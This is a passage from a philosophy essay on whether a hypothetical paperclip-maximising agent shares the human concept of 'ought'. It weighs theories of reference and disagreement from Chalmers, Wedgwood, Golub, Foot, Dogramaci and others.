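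An expressivist can reply that the relevant attitudes may be more like plans for what to do in someone else's position than like simple wants. The historians could have conflicting plans for what to do in Caesar's place, and the general could plan to hold the hill if he were the enemy. Conflicting plans are a better rival to Chappell's explanation than conflicting wants.

### A test for verbal disputes

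One of Chappell's correspondents asked how a disagreement that nothing could resolve differs from two people talking past each other. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. It starts with William James's example of a squirrel that clings to a tree trunk and keeps the trunk between itself and a man walking around the tree. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it. Once the people arguing distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

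Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for something the parties still disagree about. The remaining disagreement has to be part of the original one, so that settling it would settle the original dispute if both parties were reasonable. If there is no such disagreement, the dispute was verbal, with one exception.

When people argue about what something is, he suggests giving each side a new word. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We can call these freedom<sub>1</sub> and freedom<sub>2</sub>. The philosophers may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom<sub>2</sub>, in which case their dispute was not just about the word "freedom". If they agree about this and all similar questions, their dispute was probably just about the word.

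Chalmers also shows that a dispute can be verbal when the speakers mean the same thing. Suppose both people arguing about the squirrel use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. One then asserts what the other denies, so one of them is wrong, but only about what the phrase means. Similarly, if the paperclip agent learned "ought" from us and used it to mean whatever we mean, its verdict could contradict ours merely because it had misunderstood the word. A shared meaning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a disagreement about more than words.

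To run the test on the bridge, we have to ban "ought", "should", "reason" and related expressions such as "worth doing". We can call an act ought<sub>P</sub> if it has *P*, and ought<sub>H</sub> if it has *H*.

| Claim | Human | Paperclip agent | Does it avoid the banned words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting the bridge is ought<sub>P</sub> | True | True | Yes |
| Leaving it standing is ought<sub>H</sub> | True | True | Yes |
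| The human wants the bridge to stand and the agent wants the steel | True | True | Yes |
| There is most reason to do what is ought<sub>P</sub> | False | True | No |

The human and the agent agree about every claim we can still make. This would show that their dispute is verbal, if not for an exception Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. Suppose a language had only one moral word, "good". If we banned it, two speakers might be unable to say what they disagreed about, but this would not show that their disagreement was verbal. Chalmers thinks the exception is rare in English and arises only for words that express especially primitive concepts, which he calls *bedrock* concepts.

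His point about "good" also applies to "ought". If we ban "ought", people will talk about reasons, and if we ban "reason", they will talk about what is justified or worth doing. We can explain these expressions in terms of one another, but it is hard to explain any of them without using one of the others. By contrast, astronomers who can't use the word "planet" can still describe Pluto's size and orbit, and they don't seem to have left anything out.

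Chalmers's own method also gives a reason to think that normative disputes can be real. When he applies his test to other philosophical disputes, a normative question often remains, such as which kind of freedom is valuable. If all normative disputes were verbal, some disputes that seem to pass his test would be verbal too.

A sceptic may object that anyone could defend a verbal dispute as substantive by claiming that its key word is bedrock. Two philosophers might agree on everything about freedom<sub>1</sub> and freedom<sub>2</sub> but still insist that there is a further question about which is *really* freedom. Chalmers finds it hard to see what this question could amount to, and thinks it would be fetishistic to value the answer for its own sake. Yudkowsky could make the same complaint about someone who knows which acts are ought<sub>P</sub> and ought<sub>H</sub> and still asks what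 one ought to do. We can't use the test to answer this complaint, since Chalmers says we need independent grounds for deciding whether a dispute is verbal or we have run out of other words for stating it.

One way to distinguish real disagreement from a difference in vocabulary is to consider what would happen if the parties came to apply the word "ought" in the same way. If we persuaded the relabeller, for whom "ought" is only an abbreviation, to use the word as we do, it would say that it ought to leave the bridge standing but would still melt it, because only its vocabulary would have changed. If we persuaded the paperclip agent that it ought to leave the bridge standing, and its judgments about reasons guided its conduct, it would change its mind about what to do and leave the bridge alone.

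This gives a partial answer to Chappell's correspondent. People are talking past each other if they would have nothing left to disagree about once they clarified their words. A disagreement is irresolvable if something would be left but nothing would bring them to agree about it. Two people might guess differently about whether the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi contain an even number of odd digits. They may never find out who is right, but they understand each other. The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic determines the answer about pi, whereas it is controversial whether anything determines who is right about the bridge. The paperclip agent's change of conduct does not settle whether anything does, since an expressivist would expect that change too.

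### How much of the argument survives

If Plunkett and Sundell are right, disagreement between the human and the agent does not prove that they share a concept, so Chappell can't refute Yudkowsky just by pointing to the disagreement. But he has other grounds for saying that the agent has our concept. It uses "ought" to decide what to do and to criticise others, and it aims at a standard that its own desires don't set. We can describe the agent this way before asking whether it disagrees with anyone.

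The disagreement matters more to step 3 of Chappell's argument, which requires that the two verdicts cannot both be true. None of the alternatives to a contradiction fits easily with everything he says about the case. A dispute about words either presupposes a shared "should" or reduces to a conflict of attitudes. The two sides cannot have conflicting background beliefs if they know all the non-normative facts and share no normative concept. They can still have conflicting attitudes, but that alone doesn't make either side mistaken, and Chappell thinks one or both might be.

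Yudkowsky could also accept that Chappell has described our concept correctly and recommend that we replace it. McPherson and Plunkett distinguish explaining how people actually think and talk about normative matters from asking how they should. Using "right" for the computation that Yudkowsky describes might be sensible, especially if nothing meets the standard set by our present concept. But this would be a reason to change the concept, and Chappell's claim is about the concept we have now.

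## What could make two agents' "ought" refer to the same thing

If the human's "ought" and the paperclip agent's "ought" refer to one property, melting the bridge either has that property or lacks it, so one of their verdicts is false. Chappell would then have the contradiction that step 3 requires. But something has to explain how two such different thinkers refer to the same thing. If each one's desires fix what the word refers to, the agent is talking about the paperclip property *P* and the human about her property *H*. Boyd's causal theory gives the same result when different properties have regulated their use of the word.

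A community's moral beliefs don't guarantee a common reference either. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, discusses Frank Jackson's theory, which starts from the moral beliefs people hold most widely and firmly. If we replace the moral words in these beliefs with variables, each word refers to whatever makes the resulting statements true. Jackson applies this to a "mature" version of the beliefs, which Eklund takes to be the present ones with any incoherence removed. In a community of paperclip agents, the firmest belief would be that one ought to make paperclips. That belief is coherent, so it would remain in the mature version, and their "ought" would refer to *P*.

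### From a rule of reasoning to a property

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories on which the meaning of a word or thought depends, roughly, on the role it plays in a person's language or thinking (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Conceptual Role Semantics*). Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, uses the word "red" to contrast these theories with more familiar ones. On a more familiar theory, "red" means what it does because it stands for redness. A conceptual role theorist starts instead from the word's connections with others such as "coloured" and "crimson", but can add that these connections settle which property "red" stands for.

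In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood applied this approach to ethics, arguing that a moral term's role in practical reasoning is enough to determine the property it stands for, if it stands for one. His main example is the thought that one act is, all things considered, a better thing to do than another. Suppose the paperclip agent accepts that melting the bridge is, all things considered, a better thing for it to do now than leaving the bridge alone. By Wedgwood's rule, this commits the agent to intending to melt the bridge rather than leave it, if it does either. In *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (2017), Sinclair explains that "commits" means roughly that if the judgment is rational, so is the intention. Under Wedgwood's similar later rule for "ought", judging that one ought to do something rationally commits one to intending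 to do it.

The word "and" is a simple case that helps explain how a rule about intentions could connect a word to a property. Anyone who understands "and" will infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and will infer either of these from the longer sentence. These inferences are certain to lead from truths to truths only if the longer sentence is true exactly when both shorter ones are. So the rules for using "and" settle what it contributes to the truth of a sentence, without anyone having to point at something it names.

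Inferences are good if they lead to truths, and intentions are good if they are correct. According to Golub's *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, Wedgwood thinks that "ought" commits us to plans and refers, roughly, to the property that makes those plans correct or genuinely worth choosing. The explanation has four steps when applied to the bridge.

1. When the paperclip agent judges that it ought to melt the bridge, the judgment commits it to intending to melt the bridge.
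2. The same rule governs the human's "ought" when she thinks about her own acts.
3. A concept with this rule refers to whatever property of an act makes it correct to intend that act.
4. So the agent's "ought" and the human's "ought" refer to the same property.

The agent's desire for paperclips explains why it applies "ought" to melting the bridge, but doesn't help determine what the word refers to. By contrast, the relabeller's basic rule for the word is to call an act "ought" if the act would yield the most paperclips, and any intention the relabeller forms comes from its desire for paperclips.

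One gap in this explanation is that the rule covers only a thinker's judgments about its own acts, whereas the human is judging what the agent ought to do. But Wedgwood's concept includes the person acting, since it is the concept of one act's being a better thing *for someone* to do than another. The rule fixes what this relation is through the cases where the thinker is that someone. The human can then use the same relation to think about the agent, just as she can wonder what Caesar ought to have done without intending to do anything herself.

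Schroeter and Schroeter object in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* (2003) that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". They argue that, on one of two interpretations of what he requires for competence with a moral term, nothing justifies assigning the term a normative property. The paperclip agent illustrates their worry. If we look only at how its mind works, we find a judgment that reliably leads to intentions, and *P* fits this pattern as well as any other property does.

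A defender can answer that the role is not meant to pick out a property by itself. The phrase "the tallest building in town" refers to a particular building only because of how tall the buildings are, and two visitors can both use it while disagreeing about which building it is. Likewise, the role of "ought" would give the agent and the human a shared description, and the facts about which intentions are correct would determine which property fits it.

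This answer relies heavily on the word "correct". A subjectivist about reasons can accept the rule and hold that an intention is correct when it best serves the desires of whoever has it. "Ought" would then refer, for both speakers, to what best serves the desires of whoever is acting. The verdicts about the bridge would contradict each other, and the agent would be right, because melting the bridge best serves its desires. So Wedgwood's explanation could give Chappell step 3 but not step 4, the claim that no body of facts about the desires settles who is right.

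But if no intention is ever correct in the sense Wedgwood needs, "ought" refers to nothing, whoever uses it. The human and the agent would still share a concept, because the same rule would govern their thinking. This fits Chappell's view that we could discover there are no normative facts without changing our concept.

### Same role, same reference

Wedgwood's theory is one way to support what Eklund calls *referential normativity*, the more general thesis that concepts with the same normative role must have the same reference. Eklund asks us to imagine a community that speaks a language much like English and uses "good", "right" and "ought" in deliberation and advice exactly as we do, although those words are true of different things in its language. If referential normativity holds, such a community is impossible. Eklund points out that several popular theories, including Boyd's and Jackson's,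 allow such a community and so would be false if the thesis were true. He also thinks the possibility of such a community raises a serious challenge for normative realists.

Referential normativity can't hold for every concept that guides conduct. The word "rude" plays much the same role in two countries if people in both avoid what they call rude and disapprove of others who do it. But if people in one country call slurping soup rude and people in the other call it polite, both may be right. Golub therefore distinguishes referential normativity from *conceptual normativity*, the thesis that sameness of role guarantees sameness of *concept*. He thinks etiquette concepts satisfy conceptual normativity but not referential normativity. We can rule out Eklund's imagined community only if "ought", in the sense that settles what to do, satisfies both.

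This affects how much Chappell can conclude from the way the paperclip agent uses "ought". Using the word in decisions and criticism may be enough to show that the agent has our concept. But if "ought" were like "rude", the agent and the human could share the concept and both be right about the bridge.

Robert Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, states a version of the thesis for moral wrongness. On his version, a thinker's concept picks out moral wrongness if judging that an act falls under it makes the thinker blame people for the act unless they have an excuse, and judging that the act does not fall under it prevents such blame. His two communities, Utilitas and Kantopia, differ much as Earth and Moral Twin Earth do. According to those who accept the thesis, the communities' views about killing one person to save many conflict because their concepts are tied to blame in the same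 way and so pick out the same thing.

The paperclip agent may never blame anyone, so this version may not apply to it. But Williams chose blame only as a definite example, and he says his argument is equally valid for a role in the thinker's own deliberation. He derives this stability of reference from a theory about how to interpret thinkers, but doesn't try to prove it. He concedes that people who reject the conclusion may treat the derivation as an argument against the theory.

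That warning applies to the paperclip agent. In its case, referential normativity comes close to restating step 3, so Chappell can't use the thesis as independent evidence that the verdicts contradict each other. He needs a plausible theory of reference that implies the thesis.

### Properties that are easy to refer to

Alternatively, the two agents' "ought" might refer to the same thing because of the property itself. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain time *T*, or blue and first observed after *T*. Before *T*, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. So how people have applied "green" to emeralds doesn't settle which of the two properties they mean, yet they obviously mean green.

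Some philosophers explain this by saying that green is easier to refer to because it marks a real similarity between things and grue doesn't. They call properties that mark the most basic similarities "elite". On this theory, a word refers to the property that best combines eliteness with fit to how people use the word. A word can therefore refer to a highly elite property even if people often misapply the word, and philosophers call such a property a *reference magnet*.

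In 2016 Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used this idea to answer the problem of Moral Twin Earth. They wanted a single theory that explains why central normative words keep the same reference when speakers' usage and surroundings change, while many descriptive words do not. H<sub>2</sub>O and XYZ seem about equally elite, which would explain why a speaker's surroundings determine which of them "water" refers to. If one normative property is far more elite than its rivals, "ought" could refer to it on both planets, even though the inhabitants apply the word differently.

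For the paperclip agent, the explanation would go as follows.

1. The agent's use of "ought" fits *P* almost perfectly. It fits the property of being what there is most reason to do, if there is such a property and it differs from *P*, very badly.
2. *P* is not at all elite, since paperclips are a minor category even among office supplies. The property of being what there is most reason to do is highly elite.
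3. If this difference in eliteness outweighs the difference in fit, the agent's "ought" refers to what there is most reason to do.
4. The human's "ought" refers to the same property, so at most one of the verdicts is true.

The third step is the doubtful one. We and the twins agree about most cases and disagree about some, such as the footbridge, so a magnet would only have to outweigh a modest amount of error. The paperclip agent disagrees with us about nearly everything people do. If a magnet were strong enough to outweigh that much error, words that shouldn't refer to it might do so too, such as the relabeller's abbreviation, which applies to exactly the same acts as the paperclip agent's "ought".

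The obvious remedy is to let a word's normative role determine whether a normative magnet can attract it. The paperclip agent's "ought" would then be eligible because the agent uses it to decide and to criticise, and the relabeller's abbreviation would not be. But then the role mainly distinguishes the two agents, and eliteness only helps to explain why the role leads to one property rather than another. Adding eliteness could still be worthwhile, because Schroeter and Schroeter doubted that the role alone could single out one property.

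The agent's usage may also fit ours better than its verdicts about bridges suggest. A well-informed agent would agree with us about most reasons for belief, such as that tracks in the snow are a reason to believe a fox has passed. If it uses one word for reasons for belief and reasons for action, a candidate reference that makes all its verdicts true would have to combine evidence's support for a belief with an action's production of paperclips. That combination looks a good deal like grue. But this point depends on the agent having one concept that covers both kinds of reason, and a designer could give it two.

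Golub's more basic objection is that magnetism seems to permit what referential normativity forbids. Eliteness and fit with usage are both matters of degree, so a community could use "ought" so differently from us that the word refers to something else, even though it plays the same role as ours. Dunaway and McPherson can reply that they set out to explain our judgments about cases like Moral Twin Earth, which does not require guaranteeing shared reference for every possible speaker. That reply is fair, but the guarantee matters for a speaker like the paperclip agent.

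Magnetism also implies that whether the agent and the human share a subject depends on what the world contains. If no normative property is elite, each speaker's "ought" refers to whatever best fits that speaker's usage. The human and the agent would then be talking about different things, although nothing about their thinking had changed. Wedgwood's theory serves Chappell better here, because the two can still share a rule even if there turns out to be nothing for it to lead to.

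### A shared attitude first

Sinclair agrees with Wedgwood that a connection to motivation is part of what makes a concept a moral one. But he argues that this account can't plausibly be combined with the claim that moral concepts refer to robust properties in the world. He concludes that the only plausible conceptual role theory of moral terms is a form of noncognitivism. Expressivists accept this conclusion and explain how agents can share a concept without appealing to a shared reference.

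Chrisman finds a version of this strategy in Simon Blackburn's work, where the concept of wrongness is a position in a network of mental transitions. People move from believing that something causes unnecessary suffering to believing that it is wrong, and from believing that it is wrong to intending not to do it and preferring that others not do it. The paperclip agent makes the second kind of move but not the first, because it judges things wrong when they lose paperclips, never because a town suffers. So an expressivist who wants to say that the agent shares our concept must treat the transitions from "wrong" to intention as essential to the concept, and the transitions from suffering to "wrong" as opinions. Chrisman thinks Blackburn does need to distinguish a core role from everything else that happens to accompany a word.

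Gibbard's theory, which treats such judgments as something like plans, makes this distinction. The paperclip agent plans to melt the bridge. The human, like the historians thinking about Caesar, plans for someone else's position. She plans to leave the bridge standing if she is ever in the agent's place, with the agent's body and even its desires. The two plans are for the same situation, and nobody could carry out both. The human and the agent share this kind of planning, and they can share it whatever each of them plans to do.

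As Golub reports, Gibbard then argues that every coherent planner is committed to the view that some natural property constitutes what one ought to do. He uses "natural" broadly enough to include properties such as being willed by God. The argument relies on the principle that what one ought to do can't differ between two situations unless they also differ in some non-normative way. Someone with a plan for every possible situation could therefore describe, without using normative words, what all the planned acts have in common. That description would be short for the paperclip agent but might be endless for a human.

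Golub combines expressivism with naturalism, the view that normative properties are natural ones, and calls the result *quasi-naturalism*. In its simplest version, the statement that cheating on your taxes is wrong expresses two linked states of mind: disapproval of acts that have a certain natural property, and a belief that cheating has that property. A utilitarian and an egoist may have different properties in mind, but their states have the same structure, and Golub thinks this is enough for them to share the concept of wrongness. The table extends his account to the verdicts about the bridge.

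| | Human | Paperclip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Favours acts that have | *H* | *P* |
| Believes that melting the bridge | lacks *H* | has *P* |
| Concludes that the agent | ought to leave it standing | ought to melt it |
| Thinks that "ought", in both their mouths, refers to | *H* | *P* |

The last row follows from Golub's *deflationary* treatment of truth and reference. On a deflationary account, calling a claim true adds nothing to the claim, so "It is true that the agent ought to melt the bridge" amounts to "The agent ought to melt the bridge". Golub thinks that, likewise, asking what "wrong" refers to is just asking which acts are wrong. So the human and the agent have to work out what "ought" refers to by working out what one ought to do. They will reach different answers, but each will hold that a single answer applies to both of them.

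In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub starts with a concept that both speakers share and leaves them to argue about what it refers to. Wedgwood's theory and magnetism start instead with a common reference, which is supposed to explain why the speakers' verdicts contradict each other. The paper contrasts Golub's approach with Boyd's view that extraterrestrial linguists with no moral commitments could discover what our word "good" refers to. If Golub is right, a visiting linguist with no view about what anyone ought to do could find out that the human and the agent use the same concept, but couldn't say what it refers to.

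Some naturalists had already proposed that settling what moral words refer to requires moral argument. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggested that a moral word refers to a property that both regulates its use and counts as significant in the best moral theory. Golub thinks this is an improvement but does not yet explain radical disagreement. He assumes for the sake of argument that Kant's moral theory is correct, and imagines a community that builds its morality around preserving honour and eliminating impurity. The property Kant cared about doesn't seem to regulate this community's use of "wrong", so Sayre-McCord's account leaves it unclear how their word could refer to that property. The paperclip agent is an even more extreme case. Golub concludes that naturalists should also let a concept's practical role determine which concept it is.

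He still has to explain why "ought" isn't like "rude". For this he borrows Michael Ridge's theory that "ought" always involves some standard, which varies with the kind of claim. A claim about etiquette describes what the local standards recommend. But "you ought to give a large part of your income to charity", when it concerns what to do all things considered, means that any *acceptable* standard of practical reasoning would recommend it. Judging a standard acceptable means taking up a practical stance that doesn't rule it out. Ridge explains what it is to *think* a standard acceptable but leaves open what makes one acceptable. On Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, the speaker's values determine what would make the "ought" claim true.

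Eklund finds this too convenient. Someone with the right attitudes can say that torturing babies for fun is wrong and that anyone who denies it believes something false, but a person with the opposite attitudes can say the corresponding things just as appropriately. Golub replies that the objection confuses two ways a claim can be appropriate. The paperclip agent's verdict is appropriate as a sincere expression of its attitudes, but to settle whether it is true, we have to ask whether the agent ought to melt the bridge.

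The reply seems right, because a person can sincerely assert something false, but the human and the agent will each think the other is sincere and mistaken. Golub admits this is a problem, but says it is an old one about how anyone could know who is right in a deep moral disagreement. That problem arises only if the two sides already disagree about a common subject, so it doesn't undermine his explanation of how they share one.

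Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the *same* role. Gibbard speaks of the last "ought" before action, and Eklund asks why there should be only one such concept. There might be several, with slightly different roles and different references, each with an equal claim to be the last word in deliberation. The paperclip agent may well use a different one from ours. People often put off what they judge they ought to do. If the agent never puts such things off, its "ought" has a slightly different role from ours, closer to that of our "must".

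Golub considers a similar case, in which another community's "ought" has a stronger connection to action than ours. If we say that we ought to give a large part of our income to charity and they say that we ought to keep most of it, our claims conflict even though their "ought" is more closely tied to action. For an expressivist, whether two people share a concept matters only because it helps us recognise when they disagree, and people whose concepts are merely similar can disagree too. Wedgwood's account instead allows the human and the agent to be subject to exactly the same rule, even if only the agent always follows it, because the rule specifies which intention a judgment rationally commits one to.

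Expressivism thus gives Chappell a concept that agents can share despite almost any difference in their desires, and it lets their verdicts contradict each other, at least in the deflationary sense. But it also makes a mind-independent standard something that people express by their attitudes. For Golub, someone who says it is an *objective* fact that cheating is wrong expresses disapproval of cheating even in situations where we ourselves would not disapprove of it. Chappell would probably want more than this, since he thinks of the standard as something we try to get right in our judgments.

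### The answer that the concept is primitive

Non-naturalists often say that the concept of a reason is primitive, meaning that we can't explain it in other terms. Moore thought this about goodness, which he compared to yellow because nobody can explain yellow to someone who doesn't already know it. Chappell similarly treats the reasonable as a basic notion. On this view, the agent and the human disagree about the bridge because both are thinking about what there is reason to do, and any attempt to say this in other words changes the subject.

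We can explain what it takes to have a concept even if we can't define it. Sinclair illustrates the difference with the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief. If the theory were correct, people who had mastered the concept would apply "knowledge" exactly where they were prepared to apply "justified", "true" and "belief", and we could derive a definition from this pattern. Other concepts have roles that yield no definition, because mastering them involves recognising typical examples or being disposed to feel or act in certain ways. If the role of "ought" consists largely in its connection to intention, this would explain why every attempt to define it in descriptive terms leaves something out. So a non-naturalist can accept a role theory of what it takes to have the concept and still deny that the concept can be defined. Enoch does something like this, since according to Sinclair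 he follows Wedgwood's programme in most respects.

A stricter primitivist refuses to give any account of what having the concept consists in. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how two agents come to share the concept. Suppose the human's primitive concept picks out one non-natural property, the artificial agent's picks out another, and each uses its own concept to decide what to do. Eklund notes that nothing about non-naturalism immediately rules this out. Neither could define its concept for the other, and each would find its own familiar. If someone asks why we should think the two have one concept between them rather than two, the strict primitivist can only repeat that they share one.

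The comparison with yellow doesn't explain what would make two agents' "ought" refer to the same thing. Two people share the concept of yellow because yellow things affect their eyes in similar ways, and we can check this by asking them to sort lemons from limes. But non-naturalists usually don't think normative properties affect anyone's senses, and the human and the artificial agent sort acts very differently.

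The strict primitivist could answer that every theory stops explaining somewhere, and that Chappell needs only the possibility of an agent that shares our concept. We were confident that other people shared our concepts long before anyone had a theory of reference. This is a reasonable defence, because the lack of an explanation does not show that the agent is impossible. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who explains what "should" refers to and denies that anything is left of the concept once we remove the values. To answer him, it helps to identify something that remains. Someone who wanted to build the paperclip agent would also need to know what remains. Being told to give the agent the primitive concept of a reason would not tell them what to build, whereas Wedgwood or Gibbard would give them some guidance, which is to make the agent's judgments about what it ought to do settle what it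 intends.

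## How much agreement a shared concept requires

The paperclip agent disagrees with us about almost everything there is reason to do. Some philosophers would say that this is too much disagreement for us to share a concept with it. Someone who says that Pluto is a planet disagrees with astronomers, but someone who calls only teapots "planets" is using the word for something else. An agent that thinks only paperclips are worth making might likewise be using "reason" for something else.

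### Foot on clasping the hands

Philippa Foot gave an early version of this objection in her late-1950s paper "Moral Beliefs". Her opponents, who included Hare, thought that a judgment counts as moral because of the attitude it expresses, whatever it is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, she compared calling something good with being proud of it. Pride is a feeling, but we can't feel it about just anything. A gardener who believes that her pumpkin has won a prize can be proud of winning, but not once she learns that someone else's pumpkin won. It also makes no sense to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke.

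Foot imagines a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and who praises other people for doing it. She argues that he is not making a moral judgment unless he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm. If he thought it kept a disease away from his village, he would be making a moral judgment based on a medical mistake.

Hare's cannibals could probably pass this test, since courage and a fearsome reputation are useful to people surrounded by enemies. The paperclip agent fails it, because it does not think paperclips do anyone any good, and it would melt the bridge knowing whom this would harm. If Foot is right, the agent is not making a moral judgment when it says "It is morally good to melt the bridge".

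This is persuasive about the word "moral", but it does not settle whether the agent can think about reasons. Foot's later view illustrates the difference. In "Moral Beliefs" she argued that everyone has reason to be just, because the virtues serve a person's interests as sound limbs do. By 1972 she had given this up and held that people have reason to be moral only if they care about the relevant things, though she still thought that facts about human life limit what can count as moral. She wrote that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty "of villainy but not of inconsistency".

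Foot still thought that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whatever they want. The paperclip agent would dismantle itself for the wire if that yielded more paperclips, so if it has interests at all, she would presumably call it irrational. But this would be a criticism of its judgment about what to do, so it would apply only if the agent had made such a judgment.

### Interpretation by charity

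Suppose a linguist's translation manual implies that the speakers of some language constantly say that rivers are dry and fire is cold. We would conclude that the manual was wrong. This reasoning follows the *principle of charity*, which tells us to assign meanings that make speakers mostly right or, in another version, mostly reasonable. Many philosophers think the principle is also part of what makes a word mean what it does.

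Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, calls the two versions Truth-Max and Rationality-Max. According to Truth-Max, the correct interpretation of a thinker is the one that assigns the thinker the most true beliefs, within constraints that the rest of the theory must supply. This still allows for large errors. If kidnappers turned you into a brain in a vat overnight, most of your beliefs about your surroundings would be false the next morning. In time, though, your beliefs would come to be about your new surroundings, and many would be true again.

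Truth-Max seems to count against Chappell. If the paperclip agent's "ought" means what ours does, and we are mostly right about what people ought to do, nearly all the agent's verdicts are false. If its "ought" refers to the paperclip property *P*, they are all true. Chappell could reply that the agent would still have plenty of true beliefs about steel, rivers and the needs of towns. But this shows only that we *could* interpret it as wrong about what to do. Under Truth-Max, we should prefer an interpretation with fewer errors if one is available.

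Chappell's better answer is that the agent's criticism of us would make no sense if we interpreted "ought" as *P*, since the agent knows that we have counted the paperclips correctly. In stating Truth-Max, Dogramaci leaves the constraints open and so does not specify how much this should matter.

### Dogramaci's escape from the moral lottery

Dogramaci uses charity to defend ordinary moral beliefs against an argument from evolution. The philosopher Sharon Street points out that we could have evolved to make very different judgments, for example that infanticide is laudable, or that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If there is a single mind-independent truth about such matters, and evolution did not select for believing it, then ending up with the right values would take extreme luck, which Street compares to winning a lottery.

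Dogramaci replies that there is a lottery only if these possible people would contradict us. If evolution had given them different concepts along with their different values, each group could be right about its own subject. He has no firm intuition about whether they would disagree with us, and thinks that finding out requires a theory of what determines the content of thoughts.

He argues that Street and Gilbert Harman both rely on Truth-Max without naming it. Harman compared moral claims to claims about mass. Einstein showed that an object has a certain mass only relative to a frame of reference, but Harman thought it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that everyone before Einstein had false beliefs about mass. Harman thought it more charitable to interpret them as having been right about relative mass, and he thought moral claims are likewise true relative to a moral framework. Street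 argues that we can't avoid making normative judgments and can't regard our own as hopelessly unreliable, so we must understand them in a way that allows them to be true. Both conclude that a fact is a reason for someone to act only relative to that person's values.

Dogramaci thinks they have overlooked another way everyone could be right. A community's outlook might determine which concept its word expresses without being part of what the word is about. Suppose an Aztec says it is permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian says it isn't. According to Dogramaci, they have different concepts of permissibility, and both may be right.

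Dogramaci prefers this view to relativism because of cases like that of the emperor Caligula, who enjoyed torturing others. Street has to say that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop, since on her view claims about his reasons are partly about his values. Dogramaci can say that Caligula has reason to stop, whatever he values, because Caligula's values are not part of our concept of a reason.

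This is much like the view Chappell attributed to Yudkowsky, on which values fix what "right" refers to but are not what it refers to. The main difference is that Dogramaci thinks whole communities fix the reference. Individuals defer to their communities, so a racist congressman's opinions don't come out true by his own concept. As on Boyd's theory, a paperclip agent that took over "ought" from us would therefore use it to refer to what we do, and would be wrong about the bridge, but an agent from a planet of paperclip-makers would be right in its own terms.

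The view has an awkward consequence for communities. Dogramaci says a community's moral concept applies to the things the community typically applies it to. Suppose a society has kept slaves for a thousand years and has always called this "permissible". Slavery would then be permissible in that society's sense of the word, and the first person there to deny it would be wrong. But a reformer usually thinks everyone around her has been mistaken, not that her society needs a new concept. Chappell describes the concept as aiming at a standard that isn't set by anyone's attitudes, which fits the reformer's thought better.

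### Reasonable mistakes

Rationality-Max, an idea developed by David Lewis, holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which their beliefs best fit their evidence and their actions make most sense given their beliefs and desires. It seems more favourable to Chappell, since reasonable people can be wrong. Robert Williams derives from this theory his view that concepts tied to blame in the same way pick out the same thing.

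Williams assumes for illustration that Kant's moral theory is true, and describes two utilitarians. Sally considered many cases, argued with people she trusts, and concluded that an act is wrong if it fails to maximise happiness. She blames people for whatever she judges to be wrong. If we interpret her as thinking about wrongness, many of her judgments are false, but her blame makes sense and her theory is an honest mistake. Suzy blames people in the same way but has no theory. She goes straight from "this fails to maximise happiness" to "this is wrong". Interpreted the same way, her blame makes sense but that inference does not. Williams concludes that there is no definite answer to whether Suzy has our concept.

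Williams considers people like Suzy very unusual, but Dogramaci thinks most of us are like her. Someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat has not consulted a background theory about animals. Dogramaci also questions whether Sally's mistake is reasonable. Kieran Setiya holds that the basic evidence for moral beliefs consists of non-moral facts, such as the fact that an act would harm someone. If he is right and utilitarianism is false, Sally's belief goes against her evidence, however carefully she thought about it. Dogramaci objects that Williams needs a theory of moral evidence and has not supplied one, though he does not endorse Setiya's view himself.

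A paperclip agent could be of either kind. One infers "I ought to do this" directly from "this would yield the most paperclips". Another has asked whether anything else might be worth making, considered the arguments for towns and bridges, and found them unconvincing. Only the second resembles Sally. It also fits Chappell's agent better, because that agent has to understand the suggestion that its goal is mistaken.

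Setiya's view raises a problem even for the claim that the second agent shares our concept. The agent already knows every non-normative fact, so if those facts are all the evidence there is, and they support leaving the bridge alone, its verdict is unreasonable. But Rationality-Max requires the interpretation that makes the agent most reasonable overall, even if some of its beliefs are unreasonable. If the agent's "ought" referred to *P*, its long inquiry into whether it ought to make paperclips would have been absurd, since it could have answered the question by counting. If we attribute our concept to the agent, one of its conclusions is unreasonable, but its inquiry makes sense.

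### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, set a limit on disagreement that does not depend on charity. They argue that some moral claims with real content are conceptual truths, and call these claims the *moral fixed points*. Their examples include these:

- It is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation.
- It is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure.
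- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.

In each claim, "wrong" means only that something counts morally against the act, which other considerations might outweigh. The claims are also only about beings like us, who are mortal, feel pain and can have friends, in a world like ours.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that the concept of wrongness by its nature applies to recreational slaughter, whether or not a given thinker notices. Conceptual truths need not be obvious. Until 1963, for example, most philosophers failed to see that a justified true belief might not be knowledge. They say that someone who rejects a few of the fixed points is to that extent incompetent in moral thinking, and that someone who rejects many is not thinking about morality at all.

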